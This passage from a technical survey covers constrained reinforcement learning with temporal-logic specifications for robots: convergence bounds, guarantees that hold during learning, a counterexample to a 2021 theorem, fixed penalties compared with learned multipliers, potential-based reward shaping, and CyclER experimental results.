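Here H is the last step and C̄ is the highest cost per step. (The printed theorem has 2H + 1 in the first line, but the lemma behind it gives 2H + 3.)

| Error | Meaning | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_br | How far each round's policy is from the best one for its λ | Train longer in each round |
| ε_oe | Total error in the estimated visit probabilities | Simulate more runs in each round |
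| ε_est = (C̄ + B) ε_oe | The resulting error in L | Simulate more runs, or lower B |
| ε_reg | Average regret of the multiplier | Play more rounds |
| ε_ol = ε_reg + 2ε_br + 2ε_est | How far the averaged policy and multiplier are from the solution of the game | All of the above |

The cap on λ adds an error term even if everything else is perfect. In the first case study, a move costs at most 2 and H is 9, so this term is 2 × 2 × 10 / B, or 40/B, and B must be at least 4,000 to bound the shortfall by 0.01. The shorter argument above gives C*/B instead. At a threshold of 0.9, the optimal cost C* is about 7.5, so a cap of 750 would be enough.

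A large cap makes the other errors worse. With the best learning rate, a standard bound on the average regret is about 0.59 B/√T. If B is 4,000, reducing this bound to 0.1 units of cost takes about half a billion rounds, each of which trains a policy. With B = 750, it still takes about 20 million. The estimation error can also be large. If ten combinations of state and action are equally likely at each step, 5,000 runs leave a total error ε_oe of about 0.34. This makes the first term of the shortfall bound about 7, although a shortfall in probability can't exceed 1. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm approaches the optimum with enough computation, but it gives little information about a training run of practical size.

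### Tests against the known optimum

In 2021 Kalagarla and colleagues tested the algorithm on two grids small enough for them to compute the optimum. To do so, they solved the linear program with the true transition probabilities, which the learner did not have. The tasks were the 6 by 6 corner task, which allowed seven steps to reach the corner, and the 4 by 4 patrol. They estimated the results from 10,000 runs of each final policy.

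| Task | Threshold | Satisfaction | Cost | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
| Reach the corner | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
| Patrol two cells | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

The costs exceeded the optimum by 6.9%, 1.3% and 2.0%. The satisfaction rate of 0.897 is just below the 0.9 threshold, a shortfall the guarantee allows. The standard error for 10,000 runs is about 0.003, so the true probability could be slightly above the threshold. These results are far better than expected from the theorem with 5,000 runs per round. The paper doesn't report B, η or the number of rounds, so the full bound for these tests can't be calculated.

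### Satisfying the specification while learning

The guarantee covers only the averaged policy. During training, the robot may violate its specification in most runs, which matters if it is learning on real hardware. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) aims to keep the satisfaction probability above a threshold in every training run, including the first.

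No method can prove a bound on satisfaction without prior knowledge. This method requires knowing, for each state and action, which next states are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε. For a robot on a grid, the designer might know that each move succeeds at least 90% of the time, without knowing how likely each of the other possible outcomes is. The specification must have a deadline, and an automaton tracks progress towards satisfying it, so the policy chooses actions based on the robot's state, the automaton's state and the time.

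From this knowledge, the program computes the distance d from each state to satisfaction, counted in likely moves. It also prepares a fallback policy that always takes the shortest such path. A successful move lowers d by 1, and the method assumes that a slip raises it by at most 1. With k steps left, the fallback therefore succeeds if there are no more than (k − d)/2 slips, which gives a lower bound on its success probability:

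Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{k−i}, summed over i from 0 to (k − d)/2, rounded down

With ε = 0.1 and 10 steps left, this bound is 0.93 at a distance of 6 and 0.74 at a distance of 8.

Before training, the program checks every action in every state and removes those whose worst possible next state would bring the bound below the threshold. During training, the agent uses Q-learning and can choose any of the remaining actions. If none remain, it follows the fallback policy.

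In the 2021 tests, a drone on an 8 by 8 grid had to collect a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base, with 20 steps for each leg. It earned rewards for flying over certain cells. With a threshold of 0.7, it completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 training runs. Ordinary Q-learning, trained only to complete the task, did so in 35.8%. These figures are for a relaxed version of the task, in which one leg may take longer than 20 steps if the drone still finishes within 62.

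Further tests varied the threshold and the assumed chance of a slip, which was really 0.1. Each entry gives the satisfaction rate and the average reward at the end of training:

| Assumed chance of a slip | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54.1%, 205.8 | 69.0%, 195.9 | 83.9%, 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 75.8%, 175.4 | 90.2%, 176.7 | 95.5%, 155.5 |
| 0.20 | 93.6%, 141.6 | 98.1%, 144.1 | 99.0%, 130.6 |

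A pessimistic estimate of the slip probability lowers the reward more than a stricter threshold does. At a threshold of 0.5, assuming a slip probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 lowered the reward by almost a third.

### A counterexample to the 2021 theorem

Aksaray and colleagues' theorem wrongly concludes that every training run satisfies the specification with at least the threshold probability if the bound meets that threshold in every starting state. Suppose a robot on a line has 10 steps to reach a target 8 cells away, each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, and the threshold is 0.7. The bound at the start is 0.736, so the theorem applies. Suppose also that the rewards lie in the other direction, so the learner moves away from the target whenever it is allowed to.

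For the first six steps, the program has removed every action and the fallback policy drives the robot. What happens next depends on the number of slips so far:

- With no slips (probability 0.531), the robot is 2 cells away with 4 steps left. The program now allows a free choice, because even at a distance of 3 with 3 steps left the bound would be 0.729. The learner moves away, and from this point the chance of arriving is 0.739. The fallback policy would have arrived with probability 0.956.
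- With one slip (probability 0.354), the robot is 4 cells away with 4 steps left, and it arrives with probability 0.656.
- With more slips, it can't arrive in time.

The overall probability is 0.531 × 0.739 + 0.354 × 0.656, or about 0.63, which is below the threshold of 0.7.

The proof groups runs by the last step at which the learner had a free choice and is meant to show that each group meets the threshold. But whether another free choice comes up depends on chance. In the example, the runs with no free choice are exactly those that slipped early, and only half of them succeed. The learner uses up the safety margin in the other runs, so nothing offsets these failures. The satisfaction rates in the 2021 tests were all above their thresholds, but that is not guaranteed for other tasks.

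### Choosing a policy before each run

In *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024), the robot chooses once, before each run, whether to follow a fallback policy until it has satisfied the specification or to pursue rewards from the start. If it chooses the fallback with probability p, and the fallback succeeds with probability s, the run satisfies the specification with probability at least ps.

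At first p is 1. The program counts how often the fallback succeeds and computes a cautious lower estimate of s, the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval. It then sets

p = min( 1, threshold / lower estimate of s )

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the confidence level is 99%. After 19 successes in 20 runs, the lower estimate is 0.68, so the robot must keep using the fallback. After 190 successes in 200 runs, the lower estimate is 0.89 and p falls to 0.78, so the robot can ignore the specification in 22% of its runs.

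The method needs the same prior knowledge as the 2021 method, but it allows a slip to increase the distance by more than one. The theorem requires a fallback policy that meets the threshold from every starting state, and Lin and colleagues give two ways to check this in advance. One is a formula like the binomial sum above. The other works backwards from the deadline and, at each state, assumes the worst transition probabilities the prior knowledge allows. For one small task, the formula gave lower bounds of 0.814 and 0.359 from two states, while the backward calculation gave 0.988 and 0.798. On larger tasks, the formula took a fraction of a second and the backward calculation up to 35 seconds.

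The guarantee holds only "with high confidence" because the estimate of s can be too high by chance. The program recomputes the estimate after every run, so the chance that it is too high at some point in training is greater than the stated confidence level implies.

In the 2024 tests, which used the same kind of delivery task and 1,000 training runs, the new method's satisfaction rates stayed close to the chosen threshold. The 2021 method satisfied the task more often than required and collected less reward. Overestimating the slips hardly affected the new method, because it measures the fallback's success directly. However, many of its violations are deliberate. That may be acceptable when a violation means a late delivery, but if the specification forbids collisions, a robot that ignores it in 22% of runs could collide in every one of those runs.

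### Neural networks and continuous states

All of these proofs rely on finite tables, and each runs into a different difficulty without them.

Kalagarla and colleagues' averaged policy needs a visit probability for every state, action and step, which is impossible when states are continuous. Le and colleagues allow continuous states by storing the policies from all rounds and choosing one at random before each run. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) extends the game to noisy observations and teams of robots. It also returns a random mixture, but its states are still finite and it uses a planner instead of a model-free learner. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and that any one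 policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly.

They instead prove a guarantee for the final policy alone. Their method adds a reward for randomness, which gives each λ a single best policy that changes smoothly with λ, so the policy and λ can converge together. With one policy update per change of λ, the number of updates grows roughly like 1/ε^5 for a tolerance ε, so halving the tolerance takes about 32 times as many updates. If training starts from a policy already close to the best one for the first λ, the growth slows to roughly 1/ε^3.5, and halving the tolerance takes about 11 times as many. The proof covers policies stored as tables and log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, but not general neural networks.

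Several earlier proofs about the final policy, including the tabular results in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), assume that a run can start in any state. This assumption does not hold in a temporal-logic problem, because the augmented state includes the automaton's state and no run starts in the automaton's "violated" state. Lu and colleagues do not make this assumption.

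Strong duality itself does extend to continuous states. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for bounded rewards, provided that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. The proof again uses the fact that averages of occupancy measures are valid. It allows every possible policy, however, and a network can represent only some of them. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the resulting loss is at most

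(B₀ + λB₁) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B₁ are the largest task and specification rewards per step, and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. With both rewards at most 1, λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 11, on a scale where the task return can't exceed 100.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in common use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution. Suppose the wheeled robot should pass the obstacle on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half. If its actions were drawn from a normal distribution centred between the two turns, it would most often drive straight into the obstacle. The convergence theorem, like Kalagarla and colleagues', also assumes that the learner comes close to the best policy for every λ, and nobody can guarantee this for deep reinforcement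 learning in general. Even when this assumption holds, the theorem bounds the problem's optimal value and not the final policy's constraint violation.

Guarantees that hold during learning are easier to combine with neural networks. Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on how the robot pursues rewards, and some of their tests used a neural network for this. Only the fallback policy needs a finite grid. The switching rule should also work with continuous states if the designer already has a controller that satisfies the specification often enough and every run starts from the same distribution of states.

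Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, handle continuous states by correcting the network's actions. They assume that the robot can move in any direction, with known limits on its speed and on outside disturbances. The program keeps track of how much time the robot has to spare:

time left − worst-case distance / (top speed − largest disturbance)

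Suppose a charger is 40 units away and can move up to 0.1 units per step. With 60 steps left, it could be as far as 46 units away by the deadline. If the robot's top speed is 1 unit per step and disturbances can reduce that by up to 0.2, the robot needs at most 46/0.8 = 57.5 steps to get there, which leaves 2.5 to spare. At each step, the program makes the smallest change to the network's action that keeps this margin from shrinking too fast. If there are several targets, the program first finds an order in which the robot can reach them all in time.

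In simulation, a network trained with SAC had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and did so in 99.56% of training runs. The rate was 95.2% on a harder task with one moving charger and two other moving targets. Most failures were late arrivals. When the robot can't move fast enough to keep the reserve, the program relaxes the condition, and the theorem limits the delay in proportion to the relaxation. The theorem doesn't limit the relaxation in advance or give a probability of satisfaction. The wheeled robot would also need a different calculation, because it has to turn before it can drive in a new direction.

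A designer can also test a finished policy, whatever its form. If a network satisfies its specification in 9,100 of 10,000 independent runs, the same Wilson interval puts its satisfaction probability above 0.902 with about 99.5% confidence. This bound holds however the network was trained, but only if the test runs come from the same environment and starting states as the runs after deployment.

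## When a fixed penalty gives the same policy as a constraint

A designer could avoid learning a multiplier by choosing a penalty weight w before training and never changing it. The two problems look alike:

penalty: maximise J(π) + w J_φ(π)
constraint: maximise J(π) subject to J_φ(π) ≥ ℓ

The penalised objective differs from the Lagrangian with λ = w only by wℓ, which is the same for every policy. In some problems, setting w to the best multiplier therefore produces the best constrained policy, but a small example shows how this can fail.

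### Three policies and one threshold

Suppose a robot has three deterministic policies, A, B and C, and must satisfy its formula in at least 70% of runs. The penalised score of each is w times its satisfaction probability minus its cost:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Cost | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 15 | Score at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| B | 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
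| C | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| A or B, by a coin toss before each run | 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |

If the robot has to use a single deterministic policy, C is the best one that meets the threshold. But no weight w gives C the highest score. A scores highest when w is below 15, and B does when w is above 15. C always scores 1 less than the average of A and B, so at least one of them scores higher than C.

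If the robot can choose between A and B at random, the best constrained policy is to use each in half of the runs, which meets the threshold at a cost of only 5. Using the best multiplier, 15, as the weight gives A, B and every mixture of the two the same score of 5.5. A learner that maximises the score could therefore return any of them, including A, which fails in half of its runs. The weight also doesn't depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the best multiplier would still be 15, although the robot would need to use B in three quarters of runs, at a cost of 6.5.

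Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, at the best multiplier, every optimal constrained policy maximises the weighted reward, but other policies may maximise it too. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible at a base between them. If both sites' weights are below 1, the robot never stays at a site for longer than it has to. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays at that site forever. The correct weights are both 1, but then every policy gets the same score, so the weights don't determine what the robot should do.

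A fixed weight would work if C cost 4 instead of 6. C would then have a lower cost than the coin toss and the highest score for every w between 10 and 20. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains that, in general, a fixed weight can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve of cost against satisfaction. At a cost of 6, C lies above the straight line between A and B.

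Rewarding randomness, as Lu and colleagues do, also leaves only one optimal policy. Suppose we add to the score 0.1 times the entropy of the choice among A, B and C, which measures how random that choice is. The best probability of choosing each policy is then proportional to e^(original score/0.1). At w = 15, the robot chooses A and B about equally often and almost never chooses C, so it satisfies the formula in 70% of runs. But the weight has to be accurate, because at w = 15.5 the robot chooses B in 88% of runs and satisfies the formula in 85%.

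### Why a learned multiplier can go back and forth

Let q be the probability that the robot chooses B instead of A. Its cost is 2 + 6q and its satisfaction probability is 0.5 + 0.4q. If the policy minimises cost plus λ times the shortfall, the Lagrangian is

L = 2 + 6q + λ(0.2 − 0.4q) = 5 − 0.4 (λ − 15)(q − 0.5)

The solution is λ = 15 and q = 0.5, but no term in this expression moves λ and q towards those values. When λ = 15, L is 5 for every q.

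Suppose the program finds the best policy for each λ before changing λ. At λ = 14.5 that policy is A, which falls 0.2 short of the threshold. With a learning rate of 5, λ rises to 15.5. The best policy is now B, which exceeds the threshold by 0.2, so λ returns to 14.5. The robot alternates between satisfaction rates of 0.5 and 0.9, and stopping after any round gives one of the two. Only the average over rounds matches the threshold, which is why Kalagarla and colleagues' algorithm returns an average.

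The problem remains when q changes gradually, because small gradient steps move λ and q around the solution in a slowly widening spiral. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

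Their remedy replaces each gradient with an "optimistic" one:

2 × current gradient − previous gradient

This extrapolates the latest change in the gradient, which bends the spiral inwards. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy and multiplier updates must both use it. Their proof that the final policy converges applies to occupancy measures, so it doesn't cover a neural network's weights.

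Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. Their policy receives λ as an extra input, and the robot keeps updating λ after deployment. In the two-site example, each multiplier reflects the shortfall in the robot's time at a site, and the robot goes there when the shortfall is large enough. They prove that the long-run fractions of time meet their thresholds with probability 1. This suits an endless patrol, but for a formula that the robot satisfies or violates once per run, it would amount to using A in some runs and B in others.

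### When one large weight is enough

A fixed weight is more likely to give the same policy as a constraint if the designer wants the highest possible satisfaction rather than a set level such as 70%. Moskovitz and colleagues note that a single weighted reward can nearly solve a constrained problem when the threshold is close to the highest or lowest achievable value. Theorem 3.2 of Shah and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) gives a weight large enough to achieve the highest satisfaction.

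Let V(π) be the specification return with eventual discounting, which discounts only at accepting states, and let V_max be its highest value. The theorem assumes a gap: every policy that doesn't reach V_max falls short of it by more than some ε > 0. If the task reward per step lies between R_min and R_max, and

w > (R_max − R_min) / ( ε (1 − γ) )

then any policy that maximises J(π) + wV(π) has the maximal value V_max. It also has the highest task return among all policies that do.

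The proof compares the worst case for a policy that reaches V_max with the best case for one that doesn't:

reaches V_max: score at least R_min/(1 − γ) + w V_max
falls short: score less than R_max/(1 − γ) + w (V_max − ε)

A policy that falls short on the specification can gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in task return, but it loses more than wε on the specification. Once wε exceeds that maximum gain, such a policy cannot be optimal. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the gain is at most 100, so any weight w above 1,000 is enough.

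Such a weight makes training sensitive to small errors in the estimate of V. At w = 1,000, an error of 0.1 changes the score by 100, as much as the whole possible range of the task return. V can be as high as about 100 if its own discount factor is 0.99, so an error of 0.1 is only 0.1% of its scale.

The bound is also conservative. Among the deterministic policies A, B and C, the two highest satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, a gap of 0.2. Costs differ by at most 6, so the same argument guarantees B only for weights above 6/0.2 = 30, although B is already optimal above 15. B also has a cost of 8, whereas the coin toss meets the 70% threshold at a cost of 5. The theorem is therefore no use to a designer who wants to save fuel by accepting a lower satisfaction probability.

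### Can random policies leave a gap?

If the robot may choose between A and B at random, the gap disappears. Choosing B in 99% of runs gives a satisfaction probability of 0.896, and choosing it in 99.9% gives 0.8996. For any ε > 0, some mixture has a satisfaction probability less than ε below that of always choosing B.

In Appendix B.1, Shah and colleagues discuss when a gap exists. A finite set of policies always has one, because the second-best value is strictly below the best. They also construct an infinite set, including random policies, that has a gap. In their example, states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1, each action becomes the next state, and the task is to visit the point 1 infinitely often. One policy always outputs 1. The others draw their actions from normal distributions with means between 0 and 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, so they stay far from 1.

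The example has a gap only because its set leaves out every policy that comes close to the best one. The sets used in practice include such policies. If one action at the start of a run leads to a trap, a policy that takes this action with probability α, and otherwise behaves like the best policy, falls short by the fraction α, which can be arbitrarily small. Gradient training also depends on such intermediate policies. If V changes continuously with the parameters θ, and θ can move continuously from a poor policy to the best one, V passes through every value in between.

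A gap can exist for a natural set of random policies if mistakes are never permanent. One such set, in the same task, contains the policies that output 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. For every α above zero, the robot visits 1 infinitely often with probability 1, and V = V_max because eventual discounting does not depend on how long the visits take. At α = 0, V is zero. The gap is as wide as possible, but there may be no best policy. If the task reward is 1 for each step at 0, a smaller positive α is always better, but α = 0 violates the specification, so no policy is optimal even though the theorem remains true.

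A fixed penalty can still work without a gap, and Shah and colleagues call their assumption sufficient but not necessary. In the mixture of A and B, each 0.01 drop in satisfaction probability reduces the cost by 0.15 units, so any weight above 15 still selects B. The same reasoning applies to the problems that Kalagarla and colleagues study, which have finitely many states, actions and steps. In these problems, the cost and satisfaction probability of any random policy are averages of those of deterministic policies, so a weight based on the gap among deterministic policies is large enough for all policies. This argument doesn't hold under eventual discounting because it discounts V and the task reward differently.

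With continuous actions, sometimes no finite weight w makes the optimal policy maximise V. Suppose steering x units closer to an obstacle saves x units of fuel and lowers V by x². The net gain is x − wx², which is highest at x = 1/(2w). The policy therefore always gives up some satisfaction, but only 1/(4w²), which is a negligible 0.00000025 at w = 1,000.

Shah and colleagues say the conditions for the gap are often unknown. They trained Gaussian policies and tuned the weight by trial, so the theorem explains why a large weight can work but does not certify the policies they trained. Their Appendix B.2 considers the case in which policies approach V_max but none reaches it. In that case, raising the weight keeps improving V but may reduce the task reward.

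### Penalising only the shortfall

A different kind of penalty can meet an intermediate threshold exactly. It charges the policy for falling below the threshold and gives no credit for exceeding it:

minimise cost + w · max(0, 0.7 − satisfaction probability)

At w = 20, A scores 2 + 4 = 6, B scores 8, C scores 6 and the coin toss between A and B scores 5. The coin toss is the only minimiser for any w above 15. Moving from A towards the coin toss lowers the score because the charge falls faster than the cost rises, and moving beyond it only adds cost. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism of fixed weights, since penalising violations is an established way of solving constrained problems.

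This penalty depends on the average over runs and isn't an expected sum of per-step rewards, so a designer can't simply add it to the reward in reinforcement learning. A program would have to estimate the satisfaction probability during training and, in effect, use a multiplier with only two values, weighting the specification by w while the estimate is below 0.7 and by zero while it is above.

### Potential-based shaping

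Reward shaping also adds terms to the reward, but for another purpose: to help the learner find rewards that it would seldom reach by chance. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds its discounted change to the reward at each step:

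F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. All the terms cancel except those at the two ends:

Σ γᵗ F = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero in every terminal state, only −Φ(s₀) remains in the discounted sum of shaping rewards. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this condition for runs that end. In endless runs, a bounded Φ is enough because the discount makes the last term vanish.

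If the wheeled robot's potential Φ is minus its distance to the goal's centre and there is no discounting, driving 0.1 closer from the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the distance is 4.95, gives a shaping reward of 0.1, and driving back loses it. When the run ends, the potential becomes zero, so the last step adds a reward equal to the remaining distance. A robot that reaches the goal and one that never moves therefore both receive 4.95 in total, but the first receives it earlier, which makes learning easier.

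Shaping therefore cannot replace a constraint. A penalty is useful because it changes the order of the policies, but shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)], as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves. If policy A's expected return is 6 higher than policy B's before shaping, it is still 6 higher afterwards, whatever the potential.

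Shaping can still help a constrained learner if the designer adds it to the specification reward and adjusts the threshold. With the potential above, a threshold of 0.9 on the satisfaction probability becomes 0.9 + 4.95 = 5.85. Without this correction, even a parked robot would appear to meet the threshold.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any shaping reward on transitions that isn't a difference of potentials can make the learner prefer a suboptimal policy in some environment. They trace several known failures of shaping to such rewards. For example, if the robot earned 0.1 for approaching the goal but lost nothing for retreating, it could earn more by driving back and forth than by arriving. With potential-based shaping, some steps around a loop may still earn a positive reward, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that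 no policy can raise its total return by looping.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding potential-based shaping rewards to Q-learning produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values instead.

### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

A fixed penalty is attractive because it gives the learner one unchanging reward, which standard software can maximise, and the critic's target doesn't shift with a multiplier. When the states and actions are finite, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the robot's behaviour is easier to inspect than under a randomised policy. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. A penalty is also the right formulation if the designer knows how much loss a violation causes.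 If each late delivery loses the company 20 units of fuel, then w should be 20, and B is the best policy even though nobody asked for 90%.

A constraint is preferable when the requirement is given as a number. A finished policy either meets the requirement "at least 70% of runs" or doesn't, and anyone who lowers the threshold to 60% has visibly changed the requirement. In the three-policy example, lowering w from 16 to 14 reduces the satisfaction probability from 0.9 to 0.5, even though it looks like routine tuning. Measuring fuel in different units also requires changing w, but not the threshold.

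Finding a suitable weight can take a lot of compute because each trial is a full training run. Paternain and colleagues warn that it can be as hard as solving the learning problem, since no simple relation links a weight to the level that the policy reaches. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from ordinary deep learning, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A search over penalty weights needed seven training runs, while a learned multiplier can meet this requirement in one.

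In another of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values first as penalty weights and then as learning rates for the multiplier. None of the weights came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the learning rates did. With the multiplier, the classifier was 84% accurate at the target. The closest penalty weight overshot the target and gave 74% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Using the multiplier made each training run take about 5% longer.

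Those results apply only partly to a robot. A classifier can reach an average of 70% through small adjustments, but a robot limited to A, B and C must mix two of them to reach 70% at a cost of 5.

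## What experiments show about constraints, penalties and shaping

A method may succeed on a temporal-logic task because it gives the learner more frequent feedback, adapts the weight on the specification during training, or adds memory to the state. Most experiments change two or three of these together, so a high success rate rarely shows which one mattered.

The best evidence about frequent feedback comes from Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), which Shah and colleagues proposed in 2024 for endless tasks such as patrolling red, yellow and green regions. With the usual reward, the robot gets nothing for the specification until the automaton reaches an accepting state, so it has to find all three regions by chance. It can collect the task reward immediately, so training often settles on a policy that does this without satisfying the formula.

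### How CyclER pays for partial progress

Before training, a program lists the automaton's routes to acceptance, which are the paths without detours from the initial state to an accepting state and the cycles without detours from one accepting state to the next. After each run, the program compares the automaton's recorded transitions with every route. For a route of n transitions, it gives a reward of 1/n for each of them that the run made. It keeps only the rewards from the route with the highest total. Whenever the run reaches an accepting state, scoring starts again with the cycles.

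The paper's example is a run of four steps, in which the robot reaches red at the second step and green at the fourth. It has not reached yellow, so the unshaped reward is zero. The automaton has three paths to its accepting state:

| Path | Pay for reaching red | Pay for reaching green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three colours at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
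| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The robot advanced furthest along the last path in this run, so it receives 1/3 at the second step and 1/3 at the fourth. The program doesn't have to encode that the yellow and green regions never overlap, because the robot tends to get less far along paths it cannot complete.

Paths that the robot can never finish can still affect its rewards. If it finds only red, it earns 1/2 of the full reward, because the middle path scores best even though the robot could never finish it. Finding green as well adds only 1/6, and finding yellow adds the last 1/3.

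CyclER rewards each transition only once between visits to accepting states. Otherwise, a robot could collect the same rewards repeatedly by going round a loop in the automaton that never leads to acceptance. To make this rule learnable, CyclER gives the policy a record of the transitions it has already made, so the method adds memory as well as feedback.

A completed route earns a total reward of 1, as it does without shaping. A run that stops partway keeps its partial credit, which potential-based shaping would subtract at the end. CyclER can therefore change which policy is best, but the effect is small under eventual discounting because the leftover credit is worth less than one more accepting visit. If no failing run makes more than M accepting visits, the scaled return exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most 1 − γ^(M+1). As with the unshaped reward, the designer has to know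 M to choose a safe γ.

### Rewarding each step of the approach

If a formula has few transitions, or they are hard to reach, partial credit is still rare. A version of CyclER for such cases uses the robustness of the condition for the next transition, which the program can compute from a single state. Moving from s to s′ pays

( ρ(s′) − ρ(s) ) / ( n (ρ_max − ρ_min) )

where ρ_max and ρ_min are the highest and lowest possible values. Suppose the path has three transitions, the next one requires reaching green, and no point is more than 4 units from green. A step that brings the robot 0.1 closer earns 0.1/12, or about 0.008, and a step away loses the same amount.

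As printed, the equation gives a reward only on the step that completes a transition, which would make the feedback as rare as before. In the paper's example, the robot receives a reward for every step towards green, so the printed condition is probably a mistake.

This version also changes the reward for a transition. A robot that starts 2 units from green receives 0.17 for reaching it, and one that starts 1 unit away receives half as much. The proof for CyclER doesn't cover this version because it requires the rewards along every completed route to add up to exactly 1.

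### Results in three domains

In 2024 Shah and colleagues trained policies with PPO in three simulated domains:

- In FlatWorld, a point had to keep visiting red, yellow and green regions while avoiding blue, and small purple regions gave a task reward.
- In ZonesEnv, a robot had to keep visiting four coloured zones, and hazards lowered its task reward.
- In ButtonsEnv, a robot had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and bonus regions gave a task reward.

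CyclER used robustness in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv. The main baseline used the unshaped reward with eventual discounting from Voloshin, Verma and Yue, along with their technique for reusing experience. The other two used robustness, either of the whole run or of a moving window. The researchers tuned the weight on the specification separately for each method. They then tested the best policies on longer runs, to leave time for repeated visits. Each entry gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the task reward:

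| Specification reward | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0, 45.3 | 1.8, −27.8 | 2.6, 30.4 |
| Unshaped | 0, 103.4 | 0, −3.8 | 0, 118.8 |
| Unshaped, with no task reward in training | 0.8, 30.8 | 0, −2.7 | 0.6, 13.2 |
| Robustness of the whole run | not tested | 0, −4.0 | 0, 9.6 |
| Robustness of a moving window | not tested | 0, −0.8 | 0, 35.8 |

The unshaped reward failed partly because the task reward was a distraction and partly because success was too rare to learn from. Removing the task reward raised the visits from 0 to 0.8 in FlatWorld and to 0.6 in ButtonsEnv. But CyclER did much better even with the task reward present, and in ZonesEnv the unshaped reward produced no visits with or without the task reward. On an easier FlatWorld formula with only red and yellow to visit and no task reward, the unshaped method learned, but more slowly than CyclER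 and with a lower final return.

The number of visits doesn't measure the satisfaction rate, because a policy that completes two rounds and then enters the blue region also scores 2. The results don't include how often this happened.

The robustness baselines failed for a reason specific to endless tasks. Apply the usual rules to "always eventually red, always eventually yellow and always eventually green" on a run that ends at step T. "Always" includes the last step, and from there "eventually" can look only at the last step itself. The score for the three colours is therefore

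min( ρ_red(T), ρ_yellow(T), ρ_green(T) )

The score depends only on where the robot stops, and the best place to stop is between the regions. Completing ten rounds earns nothing extra. In ButtonsEnv the obstacles do not affect the score. The margins are plain distances, so the margin for a button is never above zero, the margin for avoiding an obstacle is never below zero, and the minimum always comes from a button. The moving window could have helped, but the researchers' search ended with windows of 700 and 750 steps, as long as the training runs themselves. We can conclude little from these results about robustness as a reward for tasks with an end, such as the wheeled robot's.

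### A fixed weight in a constrained problem

Shah and colleagues call their problem constrained optimisation, but they train with a fixed weight w (λ in the paper) on the specification reward. They found w by search and list the lack of a systematic way to choose it as a limitation. The weights for CyclER were 400, 200 and 100 in the three domains, and the weight for the unshaped reward was 1,000 in all of them.

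They also varied the weight for CyclER in FlatWorld:

| Weight | Accepting visits per run | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

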